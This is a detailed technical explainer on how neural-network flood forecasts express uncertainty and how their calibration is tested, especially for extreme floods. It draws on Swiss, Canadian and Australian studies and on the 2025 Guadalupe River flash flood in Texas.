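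They will also need old forecasts, which many agencies haven't kept. When Nearing and colleagues ran their test, the archive of past forecasts from the latest version of GloFAS didn't cover the whole year, so they could compare Google's forecasts only with GloFAS's estimates for the current day. They called on agencies to archive their forecasts.

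## Do uncertainty bands hold for the largest floods?

A network whose central estimate is too low can still support a good warning if its uncertainty band reaches high enough. If a town floods at 80 mm per day, a forecast of 50 mm with a 95th percentile of 90 mm gives officials a reason to prepare. Whether they should trust the 90 mm figure depends on how the network produces its distribution and whether anyone has tested that distribution on enough large floods.

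### Three ways to output a distribution

In 2022, Klotz and colleagues used US rivers to compare several final layers that let an LSTM output a distribution. A mixture of asymmetric Laplace distributions, the type that Google's river model uses, was the best calibrated. Baste and colleagues tested this mixture on Swiss rivers, along with two layers that meteorologists had developed to correct weather forecasts.

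The mixture layer outputs 12 numbers: a location, a width and an asymmetry for each of three curves, plus the weight of each curve. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), where p(y) is the forecast's probability density at the observed flow. This penalty becomes very large when the forecast gave almost no probability to flows near the observed one.

The second layer outputs only the center μ and width s of a logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve. Its training minimizes the CRPS. The chance that the flow exceeds a level T is

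P(flow > T) = 1 / (1 + exp((T − μ) / s))

With a center of 50 mm per day and a width of 10, the town would have a 4.7% chance of flooding.

The third layer outputs 13 coefficients of a polynomial that gives the quantiles directly, so the modeler doesn't have to choose the shape of the curve. For a forecast Q of the quantile at probability q, the training penalty is

loss = max[q (y − Q), (1 − q)(Q − y)]

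An estimate of the 95th percentile receives a penalty of 9.5 if it is 10 mm below the outcome, but 0.5 if it is 10 mm above. This imbalance pushes the estimate upward until only about 5% of outcomes lie above it. The network minimizes the average penalty over 99 quantiles.

The LSTM's ceiling affects all three layers, because bounded hidden values also limit the centers, widths and coefficients that a trained network can output. For the logistic curve,

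Q(q) = μ + s · ln(q / (1 − q))

so the 99th percentile is μ + 4.6s. If a network can't output a center above 75 mm per day or a width above 10, its 99th percentile never exceeds 121, however much rain falls. The curve has no upper end, so a flood of 150 always has some probability, but never more than about 1 in 1,800. The polynomial is stricter: its last coefficient is the top of the distribution, and any higher flow has a probability of zero.

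In *Reply to RC2*, their answer to two of the paper's reviewers, Baste and colleagues say they expect this saturation in the probabilistic networks too. They think it matters less there than in a single-value network and would show up as poor calibration, but they don't measure it in the paper.

### The Swiss results over all days

The researchers trained the networks on 15 years of records from 196 catchments and tested them on 20 later years. The CRPS of the single-value LSTM equals its absolute error.

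| Last layer | Median CRPS (mm per day) | Median NSE | Average departure from a flat PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | 0.52 | 0.87 | Not applicable |
| Mixture of three curves | 0.38 | 0.77 | 25% |
| Logistic curve | 0.41 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Quantile polynomial | 0.44 | 0.82 | 31% |

The three probabilistic networks rank in the same order by mean CRPS as by median CRPS. All three have a better CRPS than the single-value network but a worse NSE, which uses only the mean of each distribution.

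The mixture's low NSE is surprising, since Klotz and colleagues had found it about as accurate as a single-value LSTM on US rivers. One possible cause is that the Swiss team combined five separately trained networks by averaging the parameters of the first curve across all five, then those of the second and the third. But the first curve may describe ordinary flows in one network and floods in another, in which case the averaged curve describes neither.

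The PIT histograms show too little probability in the upper tail. Rivers should rise above the forecast's 95th percentile 5% of the time, but they did so roughly 10% of the time for the logistic network and 12% for the mixture. The quantile network did better in the upper tail, as the reviewers Sandeep Poudel and Scott Steinschneider pointed out, but about 9% of outcomes fell below its 1st percentile.

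The result for the mixture depends heavily on how it was calculated. Its distributions sometimes included impossible negative flows, with 1st percentiles as low as −95 mm per day. When the team instead drew samples from each distribution and set negative values to zero, as Klotz and colleagues had done, the excess in the top bin fell from 143% to 39%. Setting negative values to zero doesn't change how much of a distribution lies below a positive flow, so something else in the sampling procedure probably contributed to the drop.

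A histogram of all days shows little about floods, even when it is reliable. The logistic network's top bin held about 139,000 outcomes. Even if all 1,233 of the highest flows in the test were in that bin, they would make up less than 1% of it. The rest were smaller rises that the network had also underestimated.

### What the 67% figure can show

The single-value LSTM almost always underestimated those 1,233 flows, the highest 0.1% in the test. About 67% of them lay below the logistic network's 99th percentile. Poudel and Steinschneider found this unimpressive, since most outcomes should lie below a 99th percentile, and asked the team not to overstate it.

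However, a calibrated forecast should have 99% of outcomes below its 99th percentile over all days, and this sample includes only days when the river ran very high. Over about 1.2 million days, a perfectly calibrated network would have about 12,000 outcomes above that percentile, so all 1,233 extreme flows could be among them without any fault in the calibration.

Suppose a forecaster issues the same distribution for every river and every day, made from all the flows in the test. The distribution is perfectly calibrated, but all of the top 0.1% of flows exceed its 99th percentile, so it would score 0% on the Swiss measure. Another forecaster who always issues a band from 0 to 1,000 mm per day would capture every flood and score 100%, but neither forecast would be useful to the town.

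A flood may also fall within the uncertainty band when the model gave it very little probability. In a 30-year flood at Brig, the Saltina reached about 87 mm per day. The single-value LSTM predicted 50 mm, and the logistic network's 99th percentile was 2 mm above the peak. The flood therefore counts as captured, although the network's forecast probability of a flow that high was only slightly more than 1%. A farmer whose land floods at 87 mm per day, and who has good reason to act when the chance of flooding reaches 2%, would not have acted on this forecast.

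### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the statistical problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating when nobody checks the forecasts for days when nothing happened.

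The ten similar storms, nine of which produce 20 mm per day and one 120, show how to avoid the problem. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only the part of the error above a chosen level, here the 80 mm at which the town floods:

score = ∫ from 80 upward of [F(z) − 1(z ≥ y)]² dz

It still includes every storm, so a forecast that gives too much probability to a flood loses points on the nine days without one.

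| Forecast for all ten storms | Score on the flood alone | Average score over all ten storms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 20 mm, 10% chance of 120 mm | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| 30 mm | 40 | 4.0 |
| 120 mm | 0 | 36 |

Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always predicts 120 has a perfect score on the flood alone but the worst score over all ten storms, where the calibrated forecast does best.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. They compared a good forecast, which used all the available information, with an "extremist" forecast, which added a large constant to the good one. The ordinary CRPS was 0.46 for the good forecast and 2.05 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, at 0.79 against 0.96. The threshold-weighted score restored the right order, with 0.018 for the good forecast and 0.575 for the extremist.

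Their equations also give a rough estimate of how a perfect forecast would score on the Swiss measure. If only a third of the variation is predictable, as in the simulation, about 75% of the top 0.1% of outcomes would exceed the perfect forecast's 99th percentile. If 83% were predictable, in line with the logistic network's NSE, the share would be about 15%. The Swiss figure of 33% falls between the two. It may reflect a real fault, but 15% isn't a fair benchmark, because river errors don't follow the simulation's bell curve and tend to grow with the flow.

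In the open review of the paper by Baste and colleagues, the hydrologist Jonathan Frame suggested a test with the same flaw. He wanted 68% of flood peaks to fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. A perfect forecast would usually fail this test because the test selects days by their outcome.

A tester could safely select days by the forecast, for example by collecting all the days on which the network gave about a 10% chance of passing the 10-year flood level, then counting how often the river passed it. The Swiss paper does not include such a count, although the team has promised further calibration checks for the extremes.

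### Calibration in the tail

A forecast can score well on average over all days and still give the wrong probabilities for the largest floods, which lie in the tail of the distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, build on a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that for any proper score, including a weighted one, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. The tail contains so little probability that errors there barely change the average. Combining several scores doesn't solve the problem.

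Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly with two measures. The first concerns how often the river passes a high level t:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above t / sum of all the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

If a network's daily probabilities that the river will pass the 10-year level add up to 20, and the river passes it 40 times, the ratio of observed to predicted floods is 2, so the network gave such floods half the probability it should have.

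The second measure concerns how far the river rises once it has passed t:

excess PIT = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 80 mm per day and a 2% chance of more than 100. If the river reaches 100, the excess PIT is 0.8, because 8 of the 10 percentage points that the forecast placed above 80 fall between 80 and 100. In a calibrated tail, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. This check uses only days with a flood, but it avoids the dilemma because it compares each flood with only the part of the forecast above the flood threshold.

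A forecast needs to pass both tests, one for how often floods occur and one for how large they are. A network that always gives floods half their true probability can still describe their size correctly. Another network may predict the right total number of floods but assign the high probabilities to the wrong days, and its excess PIT values would then cluster near 1.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected ECMWF's ensemble with a logistic distribution and, separately, with a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians use for annual maxima. The logistic version was about 1% better by CRPS. But its tail was much too light, so it gave heavy rain too little probability, while the extreme value version was close to calibrated in the tail.

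This is a warning about the Swiss logistic network, which had the most even PIT histogram of the three. Far out in a logistic tail, the probability shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional width s. With a width of 10 mm per day, a flow of 150 mm per day is almost 150 times less likely than one of 100 mm per day. If the probability of real floods falls more slowly than that, the network will understate the largest ones most. Baste and colleagues suggest trying a heavier-tailed distribution.

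The rain study doesn't show that such a distribution would work for rare floods. Its highest threshold was 15 mm of rain in a day. About one day in 200 exceeds that amount, while a 10-year flood is far rarer. At the 5 and 10 mm thresholds, a formal test also showed that the extreme value version imperfectly described how far rainfall exceeded the threshold.

### Ten networks that share their errors

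Many hydrologists estimate uncertainty by training the same single-value network several times from different random starts and using the spread of the results. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested ten such LSTMs on 269 catchments in western Canada without dams or other regulation. They trained the networks on data from 1980 to 2005 and tested them on data from 2013 to 2022.

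For each group of days, the two researchers divided the typical error by the spread, with a small correction because the ensemble had only ten members. A value of 1 means the spread matches the error.

| Group of days | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of predicted flows | 2.1 |
| Just below the middle of predicted flows | 3.3 |
| Highest tenth of predicted flows | 4.3 |
| Highest tenth of observed flows | 5.8 |
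| Observed flow above the 99th percentile of the training years | 10.4 |
| Observed flow above the highest in the training years | 17.9 |

When Gallant and Wilson grouped the days by observed flow, the ratio stayed near 2 over the lower nine tenths. The 17.9 figure covers 603 days chosen by their outcome, like the Swiss extremes. Because of this, Gallant and Wilson repeated the analysis by predicted flow, which a forecaster knows in advance. The 4.3 figure is therefore the better guide for an official looking at a high forecast.

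The error is still large. If errors followed a bell curve, a band meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain about 57% at a ratio of 2.1 and about 30% at 4.3.

The cause lies in what the ten networks have in common. The error of network m can be split into two parts:

error of network m = b + δ(m)

Here b is the error that all ten networks share, and δ(m) comes from the random start of network m. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's cancels b, so the spread measures only δ. A rain record that is too low, or a ceiling that the whole design shares, contributes to b. The spread also omits random variation in the river, because each network predicts only an average. Trained on the ten storms, all ten networks would predict about 30 mm per day and agree closely, and one storm in ten would exceed their forecast by 90 mm per day.

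For this reason, even an ideal set of such networks would have a ratio above 1. Errors in the discharge measurements also raise the ratio, although Gallant and Wilson argue that these errors usually stay within 10% to 20% at high flows and can't explain such a rapid increase.

Multiplying every spread by the same number doesn't fix the bands, because the error grows faster than the spread. Across the lower nine tenths of predicted flows, the error grew roughly as the spread to the power of 1.3, so when the spread is ten times as large, the error is about 20 times as large. The ratio of error to spread therefore doubles, for example from 2 on quiet days to 4 at high flows. In that case, doubling every spread would make the bands wide enough on quiet days but leave them half as wide as they should be at high flows. Fixing the high-flow bands would take a factor of 4, which would make the bands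 on quiet days twice as wide as necessary and the forecast useless for routine decisions.

The spread did rank the days well by forecast error. After the researchers removed the 10% of days with the largest spread, the typical error on the remaining days fell to 29% of its original size. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to 14%. But ranking the days by predicted flow alone reduced it to 35%, so most of the spread's ranking ability comes from high flows being harder to predict. An official can reasonably treat a wide spread as a sign that the forecast is uncertain, but shouldn't use it to calculate the chance of a flood.

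### Ways to widen the bands

Gallant and Wilson recommend a correction that depends on the flow. An agency could group its past forecasts by predicted flow, measure the ratio in each group and widen new bands by the matching factor. By their figures, the agency would double the spread for the lowest flows and multiply it by more than four for the highest. They are still working on such corrections and have published no results. The highest group would also cover everything from a moderately high spring flow to a record flood, because the archive contains too few record floods for a separate group.

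**Conformal prediction** is more general because it can put a band around any model's forecast. In the simplest version, the forecaster takes the model's forecasts for 99 past cases it didn't train on and sorts their errors by size. Adding and subtracting the 90th smallest error gives a 90% band for the next forecast. A 99% band uses the largest of the 99 errors, and a 99.9% band needs at least 999 past cases. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits an extreme value distribution to extend the method to such rare outcomes, and reports better coverage than the classical version for river flow one day ahead.

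The method mathematically guarantees that at least 90% of outcomes will fall inside a 90% band, whatever the quality of the model, provided the data are exchangeable. This means that shuffling the past and future cases wouldn't change their joint probabilities. River data aren't exchangeable, because wet days tend to follow wet days and a storm floods neighboring rivers together. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) reports the same problem for snow measurements and treats the guarantee as approximate. A changing climate weakens the guarantee further. In the Canadian test years, flows above the 99.9th percentile of the training years occurred 2.3 times as often as expected.

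Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all days. If floods occur on 1% of days, a band that contains 91% of ordinary flows and no floods still reaches 90% coverage overall. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each kind of situation separately without further assumptions about the data. A town therefore can't rely on conformal prediction alone to guarantee coverage during floods.

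**Quantile hybrids** combine a conventional model with networks trained on the quantile loss. In *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) fed a conceptual model's soil-moisture calculations into three LSTMs, which predicted the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They scored each 90% band by its width, plus 20 times the distance between the band and any outcome that fell outside it, so lower scores are better. At selected Australian stations, the hybrid's average score was better than that of plain LSTMs in six of seven regions and slightly worse in Queensland, where the errors were largest.

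Kapoor and Chandra also counted how many floods the system flagged at six stations in Queensland. It flagged a flood if any of the three percentiles passed the threshold, which usually means the 95th.

| Flood threshold | Average share of floods flagged by the hybrid |
|---|---|
| 3-year | 91% |
| 5-year | 79% |
| 7-year | 45% |
| 10-year | 32% |

The plain LSTMs flagged no floods at the 5-year level or above. The hybrid did clearly better, but its advantage shrank as the floods became more serious. The table doesn't count false alarms, and Kapoor and Chandra acknowledge that the hybrid sometimes predicted peaks that were much too high. They couldn't test 25-year, 50-year or 100-year floods because none occurred in their data.

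**Diffusion models**, which many image generators use, learn to remove random noise from examples. For a river, the model starts from noise and turns it into a plausible sequence of flows that fits the weather. Repeating this with different noise produces an ensemble. *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an hourly version by a team at Penn State and elsewhere, tested on 516 US basins for 2009 to 2014. This model generally did better than the best existing hourly networks, including at high flows, and it can take in new gauge readings without retraining. These results measure accuracy and don't show whether the ensemble's spread is wide enough in a flood.

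The daily diffusion model in *HydroDiffusion* (2025) produced better-calibrated ensembles overall, but its skill at high flows remained limited. According to the paper, the likely reasons are that the predicted peaks were too low and the ensemble members differed too little, faults that other networks share.

Engression also generates an ensemble from random noise, but in a single step. The network takes the noise and the weather as inputs, and it is trained to make repeated runs resemble draws from the true distribution. Its inventors designed it to extrapolate beyond the training data, so it is a natural candidate for predicting record floods. Kraft and colleagues published a version for time series in 2026. It would need the same tail checks as the other methods before an agency could rely on it.

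Developers can also build the tail check into training. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for a miscalibrated tail to the usual score. According to the paper, calibration over all outcomes doesn't imply calibration in the tail, or the reverse. A network trained this way therefore still needs both checks. The penalty is also limited by the number of extreme floods in the training records.

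### How many floods a test needs

The number of floods needed to test a network's probabilities depends on how small a fault the test must detect. Suppose a network gives 100-year floods half the probability it should. If its probabilities add up to 10 floods, about 20 will occur. If the network were calibrated, 16 or more floods would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, but with this fault that many would occur about 84% of the time. A sample of around 20 independent floods can therefore usually reveal a fault of this size. Since each gauge records about one such flood per century, collecting 20 takes about 2,000 years of records added up across gauges.

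Detecting smaller faults takes far more data. If floods occur only 25% more often than the network's probabilities imply, a test with similar power needs about 130 of them, or 13,000 gauge-years. Forecasts of how far the river rises above the threshold are also difficult to check with few cases. With 20 floods, the standard test detects a departure from even spacing only when the cumulative share is off by about 30 percentage points somewhere in the range, compared with about 14 points with 100 floods.

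These figures assume independent floods, but if a typical storm floods five gauges, a sample of 20 floods may represent only four storms. Gallant and Wilson calculated their margins of error by resampling whole catchments, which accounts for the similarity between days on one river but not for storms that hit many rivers at once. The true margins may therefore be wider. Resampling whole storms would address this.

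Baste and colleagues counted 139 floods between the 10-year and 100-year levels in the Swiss data. That would be enough to detect a large fault if the floods were independent, but they occurred in only about 8% of the 158 catchments with official flood levels, or roughly a dozen. Over 20 years, almost nine in ten catchments should have at least one 10-year flood. The official levels probably refer to momentary peaks, while the test used daily averages, which are lower on small, fast streams. An agency that repeats the test should calculate its flood levels from the same kind of data as its forecasts.

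Some floods are larger than any in such a sample. Saberian, Samadi and Popescu (2026), in *Probabilistic hierarchical interpolation and interpretable neural network configurations for flood prediction*, trained newer networks on the quantile loss for two streams in the southeastern United States and found them about 5% more accurate on average than an LSTM. One of the streams, the Dog River in Georgia, peaked at about 1,700 cubic metres per second in September 2009, nearly six times its 100-year flood.

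## What ensembles of weather forecasts add and what they miss

The Swiss networks used measured rain for every day they predicted. When a storm is two days away, a forecaster has only a rain forecast, which may be badly wrong. A weather ensemble represents that uncertainty, and hydrologists run each member's rain and temperature through the river model to get one discharge forecast per member.

### When rain becomes the main uncertainty

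A catchment's response time is roughly the time between heavy rain and the peak of the flood. If a town's river takes two days to respond, most of tomorrow's flow will come from rain that gauges and radar have already measured, while the flow four days from now depends on rain that hasn't fallen yet. A weather ensemble therefore adds little to tomorrow's forecast for this river but supplies much of the uncertainty range for day four.

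Flash floods arrive almost as soon as the rainfall is known. They occur in catchments of a few hundred square kilometres or less that respond within about six hours, according to the *Water Prediction Innovators Summer Institute Report 2026* (Vardaman and Djan, eds., 2026). *Outrunning flash floods*, by Pillosu, Clare and colleagues, lists four main influences: extreme local rain, wet soil, steep slopes and vegetation. Rain triggers the flood, and the other three change how strongly the catchment responds.

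On Google's test rivers, Cohen and colleagues similarly found that their forecasts were least accurate in dry regions, where rivers rise and fall quickly and forecasts depend mostly on the rain data. Snow, soil and vegetation release water slowly, which evens out errors in that data. Overestimating one day's rain therefore matters less on a river fed mostly by snow that fell weeks earlier.

### Adding the two uncertainties together

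Each member's discharge forecast has its own uncertainty, because the river model would make errors even with perfect rain. Forecasters can combine this with the differences between members by using a standard rule:

total variance = average variance within members + variance between members

The total variance is the variance of the river model's errors plus the variance of the members' central forecasts. If the river model's errors have a standard deviation of 30 cubic metres per second and the members' central forecasts have a standard deviation of 40, the total standard deviation is √(900 + 1,600) = 50, rather than 70.

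Suppose the central forecast is 420 cubic metres per second, the town floods at 500, and the errors follow a bell curve. The table shows how the stated chance of a flood changes when forecasters leave out a source of error or count one twice.

| What the forecast includes | Standard deviation (m³/s) | Stated chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Both uncertainties | 50 | 5.5% |
| Weather ensemble only | 40 | 2.3% |
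| Both, but the ensemble has half its proper spread | 36 | 1.3% |
| Both, with the weather uncertainty counted twice | 64 | 11% |

The farmer who should move the herd at a 2% chance would wrongly leave it in place in the third case. A 90% band based on the standard deviation of 36 would contain only about 76% of outcomes.

ECMWF plans to run its single-value network once for every member of the weather ensemble, which would produce the second case unless the agency also included the network's own errors. EFAS's statistical correction at gauging stations avoids this because it covers both kinds of error. On a small, fast river, however, correcting the river model can't fix a forecast that puts the storm in the wrong place.

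Networks trained on forecast rain create a risk of double counting. Google's version 2 was trained partly on archived weather forecasts, so its predictive distribution for day five already includes some of the error in a five-day rain forecast. If an agency ran a weather ensemble through that network and added the resulting spread to its predictive distribution, the agency would count part of the rain error twice.

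The overlap is hard to estimate in advance, because Google used reconstructed weather for the earlier training years. The network may also have learned to respond weakly to heavy rain forecast a week ahead, because such forecasts were often wrong. That would shrink the differences between ensemble members and offset some of the double counting. The agency would have to check the combined bands against past floods at each lead time, or train a separate version on measured rain and use the ensemble to represent the forecast error.

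The variance rule also describes only the width of a distribution. When one member in ten produces a flood and the rest produce almost nothing, the total distribution has two humps, and a bell curve fits it badly. Forecasters can instead calculate the chance of a flood for each member and average the results. If the chance is 90% in one member and zero in the other nine, the overall chance is 9%.

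### Why AI weather models smooth out heavy rain

Training on squared error affects weather models the same way it affects river models. Suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of two neighboring valleys and none on the other, and nobody can tell which. A model trained on squared error does best by forecasting 50 mm for both. A physics-based model would usually put the full storm in one valley, and it would be the wrong valley half the time.

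| Forecast | Average squared error | CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm in both valleys | 2,500 | 50 |
| 100 mm in one valley, right half the time | 5,000 | 50 |
| Ensemble with half its members in each valley | 2,500, using its average | 25 |

If each river floods after 80 mm of rain, the first forecast never predicts a flood, even though its squared error is half that of the second. The ensemble correctly gives each valley a 50% chance of flooding.

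Google's river forecasts had better timing but varied less after GraphCast was added. Cohen and colleagues attribute the reduced variation to smoothing in GraphCast's forecasts, which grows with lead time. Running such a model from many starting points wouldn't necessarily restore the flood peaks, because each ensemble member would still be too smooth.

Newer AI weather models learn to produce an ensemble directly. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. The ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS takes random noise as an input and is trained to achieve a low CRPS, so training does not push it towards forecasting 50 mm in both valleys. ECMWF began running this version operationally in July 2025.

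A good CRPS at each location doesn't guarantee realistic storms. An ensemble in which half the members flood both valleys and half flood neither would also score 25 mm. For a town below the point where the two rivers meet, that ensemble would wrongly give a 50% chance of twice the real amount of water and a 50% chance of none.

Results from individual storms are mixed. *HourGlass* (2026) presents an AI method that adds finer time steps to weather forecasts. One test used forecasts started on 28 April 2025 for the storms that caused flash floods in the southern US Plains on 30 April. The ensemble that combined AIFS with HourGlass came closest to the observed rain, but every model in the comparison forecast too little. The researchers averaged the rain over an area roughly 1,100 kilometres on each side, so putting a storm in the wrong county can't explain the shortfall.

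AIFS did better on a slow storm in early 2025 that dropped more than 1,000 mm of rain in a week on parts of Queensland, Australia. Five days ahead, it forecast very high totals near the Cardwell Range, where one gauge later recorded nearly 1,700 mm, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The mountains probably helped, because they fix where much of the rain falls and so leave the model less uncertainty to average over.

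Neither storm can show how often AI forecasts miss extreme rain. The earlier, broader finding by ECMWF's flood team is that AIFS improved rain forecasts least for extreme events.

### Several forecasts for rivers below the Andes

With neural networks, running a river model on many weather forecasts takes little computation. De la Fuente, Meruane and Meruane (2025), in *Ensemble weather-runoff forecasting models for reliable flood early warning systems*, used this advantage at river stations at the foot of the Andes in Chile. They trained LSTMs on reconstructed weather, so the networks' own errors didn't already include errors in the weather forecasts. They then tested the networks on forecasts from a US global weather model.

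The team measured flood warnings with the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, four misses or false alarms occur for every six floods correctly predicted. The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency was above 0.9, so this network, too, scored better on general accuracy than on dangerous peaks.

De la Fuente and colleagues also used the best models to estimate the chance of exceeding a dangerous peak, given what the models had forecast. A simple version would look up past cases with similar forecasts. If the river passed 500 cubic metres per second in 12 of the 40 cases with a forecast between 400 and 450, the chance for a new forecast in that range would be 30%. This method accounts for every source of error in the past forecasts, including the weather, without separating them. However, it needs enough similar cases, and a record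 flood has few or none.

### The Guadalupe River flood of 4 July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed more than 115 people in Kerr County, Texas. Weather forecasts had shown that extreme rain was possible in the region, but they didn't reliably show which river it would reach.

The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) is a US weather model with a 3-kilometre grid that produces a new forecast every hour. The High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) combines several models detailed enough to simulate individual thunderstorms. On the morning of 3 July, before the flood, both showed that more than 250 mm of rain could fall in isolated parts of Central or South Texas, according to *Some weather models predicted the Texas floods*, a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. That afternoon, another model forecast more than 300 mm in roughly the right area, so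 at least one forecast contained a storm like the real one about half a day ahead. By late evening, the HRRR showed up to about 500 mm somewhere in the region.

The National Weather Service's public forecast stayed at 25 to 75 mm, with isolated totals of 125 to 180 mm, but parts of Kerr County received 250 to 380 mm. The meteorologist Matt Lanza told the Post that high-resolution models sometimes predict such amounts when much less rain falls. A Weather Service official elsewhere in the country said that people who hear a forecast of ten inches (about 250 mm) expect that much at their own homes. Both concerns are reasons to publish a probability, which would have let the agency mention the extreme amount without presenting it as the expected one.

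The location was harder to predict. The Houston television station KPRC (2025) reported that the HRRR didn't place its extreme rain west of Kerrville, where the worst flooding occurred. According to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal meteorologists detail the science behind the flood*, the storms formed around a small circulation left over from thunderstorms in Mexico, and the Weather Service considers such systems notoriously difficult to forecast. New storm cells kept forming to the south and following the same path over the river's South Fork. One gauge near Hunt recorded 133 mm of rain in an hour. In the half hour after 3 a.m., the flow at Hunt rose from about 1 cubic metre per second to more than 470.

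*Rise of the Guadalupe River* (Baruah, Munasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the error in the National Water Model's single-value forecasts from the rain to the flooded buildings. These forecasts take their rain from the HRRR. The table lists them alongside the official warnings described in *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026).

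| Central time | Event at or near Hunt |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 1:18 p.m. | Weather Service issues a flood watch |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Weather Service issues a flash flood warning and sends it to phones |
| About 3:00 a.m. | River reaches flood stage |
| 4:00 a.m. | National Water Model forecasts more than 500 m³/s within two hours, above the 2-year level |
| 4:03 a.m. | Weather Service declares a flash flood emergency |
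| 5:00 a.m. | National Water Model forecasts a 10-year flood of about 1,280 m³/s |
| 5:10 a.m. | River crests at more than twice the 500-year flow |

The first flash flood warning came almost three hours before the National Water Model showed even a modest flood at Hunt. There was no stream gauge upstream on the South Fork, so the forecasters used radar and rain gauges when they declared the emergency. This supports leaving warnings to forecasters when time is short, although many people are asleep when a warning is issued after 1 a.m.

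Baruah and colleagues then turned the discharge forecasts into flood maps and counted the buildings under water. They compared these with a map based on high-water marks surveyed after the flood.

| Place | Buildings flooded | Buildings in the forecast map | Hour of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Camp Mystic | 118 | 72 | 5 a.m. |
| Hunt | 133 | 19 | 5 a.m. |
| Kerrville | 140 | 1 | 6 a.m. |
| Comfort | 188 | 0 | 11 a.m. |

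For each hour, the researchers combined maps from several successive forecasts and counted a place as flooded if any of them showed flooding there. This was a generous method, like taking the worst case at every location from a small ensemble, but the combined maps still left out most of the buildings. The model did forecast severe flooding in the hours before the disaster, but in surrounding basins, and the location changed from one forecast to the next.

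The errors downstream had another cause, the loss of a river gauge. By 5 a.m. much of the water that would flood Kerrville was already in the river at Hunt, so rain was no longer the only major uncertainty for Kerrville. The National Water Model normally adjusts its flow to match gauge readings and carries the correction downstream. That correction stopped when the flood disabled the Hunt gauge, and a larger weather ensemble wouldn't have replaced the missing reading.

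*Response to Reviewers' Comments* explains that the US Geological Survey estimated the peak at Hunt, about 8,900 cubic metres per second, from high-water marks. It does not attribute the deaths mainly to forecast errors. The flood rose very quickly at night, and there were also gaps in warnings and evacuations.

### An ensemble designed for flash floods

NOAA's Warn-on-Forecast System is a weather ensemble designed for storms of this kind, with 18 members on a 1-kilometre grid. *Inunda* (2026) reports a test done after the flood, in which researchers ran each member's predicted rainfall through a fast model of water flowing over land. They did this for nine forecasts, starting every half hour from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m.

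The forecasts that started around 1 a.m. were far too low at Hunt. Those that started shortly before 5 a.m. nearly matched the peak that the flood model produced from radar measurements of the rain. But the real river crested at 5:10 a.m., less than half an hour after these later forecasts started, which was too little time to evacuate the camps along the river. The paper gives their lead time as about two hours because it counts to the simulated peak, at about 6:50 a.m.

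Agreement among the members was also a poor guide. In the 1 a.m. forecast, more than half of them predicted at least 10 centimetres of water over the same 95 square kilometres. By 5 a.m. this area of agreement had shrunk to 36 square kilometres, while the forecast peak at Hunt was much higher. An official who took the early agreement to mean that the river forecast was reliable would have prepared for widespread shallow water.

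The spread came only from the rain forecasts, because every member used the same flood model and started from the same conditions. Even with radar rain, that model peaked about 3.5 metres below the real crest, partly because its 30-metre grid couldn't represent the narrow channel. Better rain forecasts would have moved the members toward a peak that was still too low. The variance rule requires forecasters to add the flood model's uncertainty to that of the rain, and they would also need to raise a band centered on too low a level.

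### When no member contains the storm

A display that shows 0 of 51 members above the flood level looks like a guarantee of safety. However, even a perfect ensemble can miss a possible flood by chance. If the true chance is p and the n members are independent draws from the true distribution, then

chance that no member shows the flood = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a flood is 5%, an 18-member ensemble would show no flood 40% of the time, and a 51-member ensemble 7% of the time. If the chance is 2%, which is enough for the farmer to move the herd, 51 members would show no flood 36% of the time. When none of the 51 members shows a flood, an agency could report the chance as "below about 6%" instead of zero.

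More members reduce this error but not the errors they share. If the weather model's grid is too coarse to form the storm, or its starting conditions lack the moisture that feeds it, even a thousand members may all miss it. Their close agreement then gives false assurance, and officials may trust it more than they would a single forecast. Combining different weather models, as EFAS and the HREF do, helps because the models are less likely to share the same fault.

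For small basins, a low probability may be correct even when forecasters know a lot. Suppose they are certain that extreme rain will cover 1,000 square kilometres somewhere within 100 kilometres of a town, with every position equally likely. The chance that it covers the town is only about 3%, because the area within 100 kilometres of the town is about 31,400 square kilometres. *Tragic flash flooding in the Texas Hill Country*, written by a meteorologist for BalancedWx, says that forecasters can't yet know, even two hours ahead, that one small area will receive 200 mm of rain in three hours.

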